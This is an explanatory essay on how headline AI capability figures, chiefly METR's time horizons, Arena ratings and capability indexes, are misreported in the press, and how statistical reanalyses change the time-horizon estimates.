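# How Headline AI Capability Metrics Are Misread

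## What the headline numbers measure

A headline metric is a single number about an AI model's ability that circulates widely without the report it came from. Companies announce such numbers when they release a model, newspapers repeat them, and forecasters fit trend lines to them. Most are percentage scores on fixed tests, time horizons, Arena scores or capability indexes.

For example, on November 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its best-known chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Two days later, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported, citing the news outlet The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

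To use that figure, a reader needs to know which tasks it covers, because a week of programming is unlike a week of nursing. The reader also needs to know how often the model succeeds, whether the week is that of someone who knows the project or of a newcomer, and whether a different set of tasks would have given three days or three weeks. METR has published answers to most of these questions. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, it usually uses a success rate of one half, and it measures a task's length by how long a skilled newcomer would take. The precision is modest because, as Faisal notes, the human times in the new set of tasks are mostly estimates.

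### Four kinds of metric

The simplest headline number is a percentage score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks, called a benchmark, that a model gets right. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. These scores don't show that the model is better at mathematics than at using a computer, because they count different things and the people who wrote the tests decided how hard each would be. A score also depends on how the test is run. The ARC Prize Foundation recorded two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of abstract puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test,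 and 99.9% with a different setup called a Provider Adapter. Both scores are genuine, and OpenAI's announcement featured the higher one.

Percentage scores also become less useful over time. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein described how this usually happens. Models do badly on a new benchmark, developers improve them, and eventually the best scores reach the ceiling, which is called saturation. People comparing a 2017 model with a 2025 model then had to judge informally how results on two different tests related. METR wanted a single measure that it could plot over many years, and chose the length of tasks.

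A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it should complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Human time is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In one of Rein's examples, a person takes seconds to choose which of a few files probably holds a password, a task that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could do. An experienced data scientist takes a few minutes to write a script of twenty or thirty lines that processes a small data file. An engineer takes roughly eight hours to repair a neural network whose internal representations of words have been scrambled. Rein wanted to factor out expertise because models could already solve olympiad problems that very few people can solve, but still struggled with errands.

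The late-2026 value is the work week quoted above, and The Information reports a doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the human times come from professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. They start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, so someone already familiar with it would probably be faster. The 50% success rate applies across tasks of a given length, not to each task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

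An Arena score is based on people's preferences between models' answers, not on an answer key. On the site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. The scale follows the one used in chess, so a lead of 100 points predicts that the higher-rated model will win about 64 of 100 decided votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51. Adding 200 points to every model's rating would leave these predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,500 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' ratings. The ratings also don't compare models with humans, because voters only choose between answers from models.

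A capability index combines many benchmark scores on one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which statistically estimates how hard each benchmark is and gives more weight to the more informative ones. The unit is arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score 130 and 150, there is no maximum, and a model's score can shift slightly when new data come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. In September, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that both models scored 53 on its own index. The two indexes differ in their numbers and in which model leads because the organizations combine different tests in different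 ways, not because either made a mistake.

### Samples, ranges and axes

Benchmark tasks matter mainly as a sample of a wider population of tasks, called the task distribution. No list exists of all software tasks, let alone of all work, so evaluators have to choose tasks rather than draw them at random, as a pollster can with a list of voters. Rein said METR favors software because the risks that most concern METR depend on software skills, AI developers concentrate on software, and a program can check the answers. He agreed that models are worse at things developers have not focused on, but thought the same training methods might carry over to those areas. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

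A sample can also be small in the range that readers pay most attention to. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January contained 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. By May it was warning on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite, and the November update added much longer tasks.

A test uses only a sample of possible questions, so its result depends partly on luck. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. On a different hundred questions of the same sort, it might have answered 65 or 76 correctly. A confidence interval gives a range that allows for this variation, which charts show as error bars. In this example, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 61% to 79%. If the method accounts for every source of error, about 95 of every 100 intervals calculated this way will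 contain the true value.

METR (2026) described in March how it calculates its intervals. It randomly redraws groups of related tasks, then the tasks within them, then the model's attempts, and recalculates the horizon for each redrawn sample. The spread of the results gives the interval, which therefore reflects chance in which tasks METR included and how the attempts went. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that the interval leaves out uncertainty in the human times, which the calculation treats as exact. Redrawing also cannot add kinds of work that the suite never contained.

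METR's horizon estimates have wide intervals. On its first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes, with an upper bound of more than 20 hours, or 4.4 times the estimate. The larger suite of January 2026 cut that multiple to 2.3, but METR still called its intervals "very wide".

On a chart, such a range can look small because time horizons usually appear on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances on that axis multiply the value by equal factors instead of adding equal amounts, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 10 hours to 20. If the axis runs from one second to 100 hours, an upper bound 2.3 times the estimate sits above it by about a fifteenth of the chart's height. The choice of axis also affects how growth looks. A horizon of one hour that doubles every four months reaches 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. On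 an ordinary axis tall enough for the last value, the whole first year lies in the bottom 2% of the chart and the curve seems to shoot up near the end, so a reader may see a sudden break even though the doubling time never changes. On a logarithmic axis the same numbers form a straight line, which a reader may see as slow, even growth.

Equal multiples of the time horizon are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The choice of metric can also change how progress looks on a chart. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so progress that looked linear in index points would look exponential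 in hours.

### Who produces the numbers and who uses them

METR produces the time horizons, and Arena produces the ratings from votes. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run benchmarks and publish the composite indexes. The AI companies test their own models and choose which results to announce. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report, and it offsets this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. Independent testers don't cover every model, however. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and in spring 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. Readers can't infer how good a model is from its absence from the chart.

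METR's chart has a wide range of users. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. Transformer, a publication about AI, admits that it regularly cites the chart too. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that the chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments. General news outlets also cite METR's work. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* told readers that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months.

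The same flaw in a headline number can be harmless for one reader and serious for another, because readers use the numbers for different purposes. An investor comparing two companies wants to know which model is ahead, so a gap of two index points may matter a great deal. A forecaster can tolerate some error in every time-horizon estimate as long as the doubling time is right. A legislator who wants to write a threshold into law needs a level that stays the same when the evaluator changes the task suite.

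### What counts as a misreading

A misreading is a claim that overstates or understates what a metric's definition or data support. Coast FM's "twice as good" is a misreading because the measure that doubled was how long humans take to do the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Nobody has shown that a model with twice the time horizon is twice as good at anything else. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review judged that people often misinterpreted the original plot because its measures were so complex.

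Some misreadings make AI look more capable than the evidence allows. Epoch AI's index does not measure whether a model can do an employee's job, but a reader may take the top place on it as proof that the model can. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard the organization sets for employees.

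Other misreadings make AI look weaker. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but someone who hears of a "week-long" horizon may think the AI needs a week. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, the upper end of what the suite could then measure. Readers who leave out "at least" mistake a lower limit for an estimate, and so underrate both the model and the progress since the previous one.

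Misreading a metric is different from being wrong about AI, because reading a chart correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the next year correctly. It is also different from criticizing the metric, since someone who thinks METR chose the wrong tasks may still understand its numbers.

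## Public claims compared with the evaluators' definitions

On February 5, 2026, MIT Technology Review published "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI", an article by Grace Huckins about METR's time-horizon chart. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told Huckins that "people are reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson, who repeats the remark, also talked to METR employees and then listed myths about the chart. According to *The Graph That Broke the Internet* (2026), a summary on an AI news site, Huckins considered METR's data rigorous and valuable.

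AInauten News' *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, a short digest of the article's warning, wrongly told its readers that METR's graph was a bar chart of how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve.

METR addresses the common misreadings on its own page. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original study, covered more of them in a note for METR nine months after the study came out.

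### Human hours and machine hours

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, but some writers read it as how long an AI can work alone. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*, an undated online book, describes "autonomous AI work sessions" that grew in six years from the length of a microwave timer to longer than a feature film. AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* has the right definition in its headline, but then says that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, can "sustain coherent work over 14 hours". METR doesn't publish how long the models take, because that varies with the provider and the setup. It attributes much of their speed to taking fewer steps, because they often write a program in one go and look up less.

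A result from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code, suggests the size of the error. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 solved one task in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI believe the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or about 6 to 49 times the machine's time. This is a single task that the model solved, so the usual ratio could be quite different.

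METR's own wording has probably contributed to the misreading. Its 2025 post introducing the metric, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, predicted systems capable of "autonomously carrying out month-long projects" if the trend continued to the end of the decade. "Autonomously" means without human help, and "month-long" refers to how long the projects would take a person, but readers could easily picture a machine running for a month.

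An agent that spends a week working through a queue of small jobs has not shown a week-long time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people, or many copies of a model, could do them in parallel.

### Which tasks, and how often

*Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, a forum post about a 2025 OpenAI model, describes METR as measuring the "maximum" length of task that models can perform. METR's 50% horizon is instead the task length at which a model's success rate, which falls gradually as tasks get longer, reaches 50%. A model with a 2-hour horizon fails at some much shorter tasks and succeeds at some longer ones.

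Horizons also depend on the kind of task. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to social media posts that applied METR's result to tasks in general, which METR's paper had not done. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay from when the best horizons were around an hour, shows how large the error could be. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, people took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 73% of the time. The best AI systems then scored a little over 40%, failing more than half of these two-minute tasks even though their horizon on METR's suite was about thirty times as long. Those scores are now out of date, but applying a horizon from one field to another is still a mistake. Kwa puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so a 2-hour software horizon would correspond to 1 to 3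 minutes.

Even in software, the time a task takes a person doesn't always predict whether a model will succeed at it. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's success rate on it, although price should roughly track the hours an engineer would need. Kwa writes in his METR note that he still doesn't know why.

Other writers leave out the success rate. *The scariest chart in AI*, an issue of the Natural 20 newsletter, says that Claude Opus 4.5 could "reliably complete" tasks that take experts more than five hours. That figure is for a 50% success rate. At 80%, METR's estimate for the same model was 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long.

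The venture capital firm Sequoia also used the word "reliably" in *2026*, a forecast published on January 14, 2026. The forecast extends METR's trend, with a doubling about every seven months. It predicts that agents will "work reliably" by 2028 on tasks that take an expert a full day, and by 2037 on tasks that take a full century. It doesn't give a success rate, but its 2028 date fits the 80% horizon better than the 50% one. Starting from 27 minutes in November 2025, four doublings bring the 80% horizon to about seven hours in March 2028. The 50% horizon, starting from 4 hours 49 minutes, would have passed eight hours by spring 2026. If Sequoia used the 80% figures, agents that "work reliably" could still fail at one in five of these tasks.

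A subtler mistake is to treat each task near the horizon as a coin toss. METR normally runs a model six times on each task. If every attempt had an even chance of success, a model would succeed all six times on about one task in 64 and fail all six times on another one in 64. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks and failed every time on about another third, each roughly twenty times the share that coin tosses would give.

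Whether failures are random or concentrated in particular tasks matters to anyone who plans to retry. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would solve about 98% of the tasks at least once. But if a model always fails at a third of them, further attempts are unlikely to raise the total much above two thirds. Knowing which third a task belongs to is therefore much more useful than knowing only the average success rate.

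### Delegated work and whole jobs

Natural 20 described the 14.5-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as nearly two work days of expert labor "replaced in a single AI session". Kwa rejects this inference, arguing that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and some is hard to check.

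Suppose an AI succeeds half the time on a task that takes an engineer eight hours. The engineer spends one hour checking the result and, if it is wrong, does the whole task by hand. On average, that takes one hour of checking plus four hours of repeated work, so the AI saves three hours. If checking takes four hours, it saves nothing. Similarly, a reader commenting on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* wrote that a 50% success rate can be transformative for a researcher who reviews every result and discards the failures, but is a disaster for a company whose AI sends its output straight to customers.

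Doubling the horizon also wouldn't double the amount of work that people can automate. Even if the AI needs help half as often, Kwa expects each remaining failure to be more complicated and to take more human work. To calculate the time saved, researchers would need to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and correcting. METR can't solve the problem by publishing a horizon at 99% success, because according to Kwa that would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and METR's whole suite had 228 tasks in January 2026.

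Claims about jobs go further. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (April 2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace entire departments. It adds that some enthusiasts treat the chart as evidence that machines will soon be able to do most of what a skilled person can, while some people worried about AI safety treat it as evidence of coming catastrophe. The article points out that the chart measures neither lost jobs nor the likelihood of an AI takeover. Sequoia told readers, right after its extrapolation, that they would soon be able to "hire an agent".

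METR denies that an 8-hour horizon means AI can do everyone's job. It says that the horizon is based on a newcomer's pace and that its tasks cover a narrow range of fields. The tasks are also much "cleaner" than real work, it says, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

This error can't be quantified because METR didn't measure jobs. Its task suite also included no back-and-forth with a person, so Kwa thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

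People can expect a lot from AI without misreading the chart. Benjamin Todd's *The most important graph in AI* explained that models that could do hour-long tasks had not automated office work because people in real jobs have to work out what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues and keep projects going for weeks. Todd expected longer time horizons to change that, which is a forecast about the economy.

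### The twofold acceleration at Anthropic

People have already misread a newer number too. On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment lasted eleven weeks and took up the time of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed the company's internal data. They estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and, separately, how much of the speedup is due to AI. The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

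| Quantity | METR's estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 times (judgment) |
| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval); 1.1 to 2.9 times across methods of analysis |
| The same growth when the analysis includes all developers' models | 1.4 times | not reported |
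| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | about 80% | "substantially uncertain" |

If AI accounts for 80% of the *extra* pace, then when the pace doubles, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace and other causes add 0.2. AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. With the same share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes roughly 1.2 to 2.6. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

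Newsroom America merged the two estimates in its summary of a November 20 MIT Technology Review article. It reported that, according to the study, AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. This leaves out the range and credits AI with the whole doubling, whereas METR's central figures give 1.8. For the Associated Press, Chan and Huamani (2026) began *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* by saying that Anthropic develops its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Further down, they limited this to "well specified tasks" and described AI as much of the reason, not all of it. Someone who read only the opening might think that new models come out twice as often.

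In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguished the pace from AI's share but labeled the range of 1.3 to 3 a "CI" (confidence interval). That range is METR staff's judgment of which values would not surprise them. The confidence interval METR calculated is narrower and is for the index.

Merging the estimates also affects calculations that start from them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, listed the two findings separately, then asked what would follow if AI were "roughly doubling" progress. Progress depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Algorithms in turn depend on researchers' labor and on experiments. In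 a simple model that weights these equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about 6 to 9 times. Starting from 1.8 instead of 2 gives about 5 to 7 times, a modest difference that Cotra's own range of 4 to 9 times covers. She then raised her estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find, and this adjustment affects the result much more than AI's exact share does.

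Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The drop to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models also has two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

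Anthropic's public statement could instead be read as understating the speedup. In a public report in August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. The public wording was consistent with that value, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to two.

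The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Bars that don't match their numbers

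OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, with a livestream that included a misleading bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The printed scores were correct, but the bars were not drawn to scale. GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 52.8%, yet its bar was taller than the one for o3, an older OpenAI model that had scored 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as the one for GPT-4o, which had scored 30.8%. The chart made GPT-5 look further ahead of o3 than it was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the mistake the same day, and the charts in the written announcement were drawn to scale.

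Elon Musk's chart of August 2026 can't be corrected in this way because it has no vertical axis and no definition of what its bars measure. *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means* (Novak, 2026) describes blue bars that grow from July 2023 to July 2026 under the comment "AI is a supersonic tsunami". The bars could stand for spending, data centers or benchmark scores. With the GPT-5 chart, viewers could at least compare the bars with the printed percentages.

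### Limitations cited as refutations

METR publishes long lists of what its metric leaves out, and critics sometimes present one of these omissions as a reason to reject the metric. Transformer's first objection to the chart is that the tasks are unrealistic, though it acknowledges that METR has been open about this. Unrealistic tasks limit what the horizon covers, but they don't make the measurements wrong. Transformer also objects that METR timed too few people and drew them from its own circle of peers. This objection does concern the measurements, because if the sample is biased, the human times may be wrong even for the tasks in the suite.

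In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses new data from inside OpenAI and Google. He used Epoch AI's index to estimate the horizons METR would find at 80% success, and got values 33 times as long as OpenAI's on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those gaps are about one and a half orders of magnitude, and METR had already written that it expected horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. METR's and the companies' measurements can therefore all be right, because they cover different tasks. Naam also criticizes forecasters who apply METR's trend to in-house research, and his figures do count against them. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the trend predict. This is more serious than the size of the gap, because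 a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged.

Because of the same distinction, Kwa can list more than a dozen weaknesses and still stand by the main result. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. He considers the long-run trend, a doubling every six or seven months when he wrote, much more important than the exact horizon of any one model. But he also passes on an objection from his colleague Tom Cunningham to which this argument doesn't apply. Most of the longer tasks lack timings from real people, so if METR consistently misjudged how long those tasks take, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

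Readers can just as easily mistake a new result for a refutation if they miss the progress reported alongside it. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America put this finding in its subheading. The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

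### How common the errors are

A documented case proves that someone made a mistake in public, but it doesn't show what share of readers make it, because correct readings are rarely written about. MIT Technology Review said the original plot was frequently misinterpreted, but its summary gives no count. Marcus wrote that "literally none of the tweets we saw" considered whether the result might fail outside software, without saying how many he saw or how he found them. Even a complete count of mistaken articles wouldn't give the number of mistaken people, because newspapers across the country carry Associated Press stories, while a small newsletter may have few readers. To estimate how common an error is, a researcher would have to draw a random sample from all public mentions of a metric, compare each with the definition, and count the correct ones as well.

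## Statistical reanalysis of time horizons

A time horizon is an estimate from a fitted curve, so even a reader who knows the definition can trust a particular figure too much. METR publishes the results of the models' attempts, which lets outsiders redo the analysis. Reanalyses by METR and outsiders change some conclusions a great deal and others hardly at all.

### From attempts to a time horizon

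To calculate time horizons, METR first estimates how long each task takes people (Kwa, West et al., *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). It pays professionals to attempt the task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts only. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2.5. A few very slow attempts would dominate an ordinary average, and the geometric mean also predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does. Ordinary averages would have made METR's task lengths about 25% longer.

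Next, the AI model attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, an attempt succeeds if it reaches a threshold that represents human performance.

METR then looks for the curve that best links success to task length. It works with the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are 0 at a 50% chance and about 1.39 at 80%. The formula is:

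log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human time)

Each time the task length doubles, the log-odds of success fall by b. METR chooses the a and b that make each model's observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds equal 0.

Suppose the curve crosses 50% at 5 hours and the slope b is 0.6. Going from 50% to 80% success raises the log-odds by 1.39, which takes 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of the task length. Halving 5 hours 2.3 times gives an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour. The same curve predicts 35% success on 10-hour tasks and 23% on 20-hour tasks.

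A flatter curve pushes the 50% and 80% horizons further apart. For Claude Opus 4.5 they were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, which implies that b was only about 0.4. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models and concluded that Opus 4.5 performs well mainly on longer tasks. This inference is risky because both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. According to a comment under the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks of 2 to 4 hours but on about half of those of 4 to 16 hours. A curve that falls steadily with task length cannot match this pattern, so the best fit is shallow.

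Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve stayed high for longer and then dropped more steeply. Barry found a substantial reduction in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

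### Why the intervals widen

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To calculate it, METR uses the bootstrap, which resamples tasks and attempts at random and recalculates the horizon each time, then drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. In his January note for METR, Kwa wrote that "we mean those error bars" and that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

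According to The Decoder, METR attributed the upper bound of more than 20 hours to limited data, and more data did lower it. With the larger suite of January 2026, METR estimated 5 hours 20 minutes for the same model, with an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. For Opus 4.6, a stronger model, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper bound for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of any task it was tested on.

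Testers need tasks on both sides of the point where a curve crosses 50% to locate that point. They had such tasks for OpenAI's o3, which has a horizon of about 2 hours on the newer suite, and its interval runs from 74 to 201 minutes, a factor of about 1.65 in each direction. Opus 4.6, however, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. If a redrawn sample contains few of the tasks it failed, the curve hardly falls before the suite ends and crosses 50% far beyond it. A sample with many failures moves the crossing less, because the model's successes on shorter tasks hold the curve up. The upper end of the interval is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is the estimate divided by only 2.3.

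More short tasks wouldn't help locate the task length at which Opus 4.6's success rate falls to half. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, points out that the model succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of roughly 16 minutes to an hour. Its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under 4 minutes therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate.

The shortage of long tasks was already affecting results in 2025, when the best horizons rose from about one hour to more than four. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks of 1 to 4 hours in the first suite, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on around 60% of the 1- to 2-hour tasks, which suggests a horizon above one hour, but METR estimated 59 minutes because the model failed every task between 2 and 4 hours. There were only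 six tasks in that range, mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model in cybersecurity for safety reasons.

In January 2026 METR more than doubled its tasks of eight hours or more, to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The next month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment and colleagues extended the suite's range again by adding far longer tasks. Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive, so the quality of estimated human times became more important.

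### Errors that the bootstrap can't detect

The bootstrap treats both the human times and the type of curve as fixed, so if either is wrong, the same error affects every redrawn sample.

METR found an error of this kind in its own calculation. Until March 3, 2026, METR used regularization, which penalized large values of b to keep the curves from following noise too closely. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length for a strong model, which succeeds on most of the suite, and tends to cross at a shorter one for a weak model. The error therefore made progress look slightly faster than it was. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 fell from the 14.5 hours that newsletters had quoted to just under 12.

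After the correction, Barry tested how much other defensible choices would matter.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 (11 h 59 min) |
|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 40% lower (7 h 11 min) |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower, as for other recent models |
| Adjust for random errors in human times | about 36% lower (7 h 38 min), though anything from 0 to 60% is plausible |

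All these changes lower the estimate, but their effects don't simply add up, because the changes partly correct for the same things. When Barry adjusted for random errors and also left out the published tasks, he got 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of the original interval. He concluded that reasonable choices of analysis generally give estimates inside METR's intervals and that the choice of tasks matters more.

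The 40% drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. It comes almost entirely from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which are public machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. The improvement is probably real, since Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimization problems elsewhere, but it still shouldn't move a general measure of software ability by five hours.

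The adjustment for random errors corrects a bias in the lengths of the longest tasks. Barry compared people who had completed the same task and calculated that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length. For lengths that METR staff had estimated, the factor was four. These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because tasks tend to land in that group partly through overestimation. A label of 20 hours is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and when it is too high, a model that completes the task gets too much credit.

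To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This method gives only a rough answer, because the extra noise had no effect on Opus 4.6's horizon in some of his simulations and more than doubled it in others.

### The human timings

Nathan Witkin made a more serious complaint about METR's human times than random error. He argued in Transformer that the times are also biased, so badly that the whole chart is useless.

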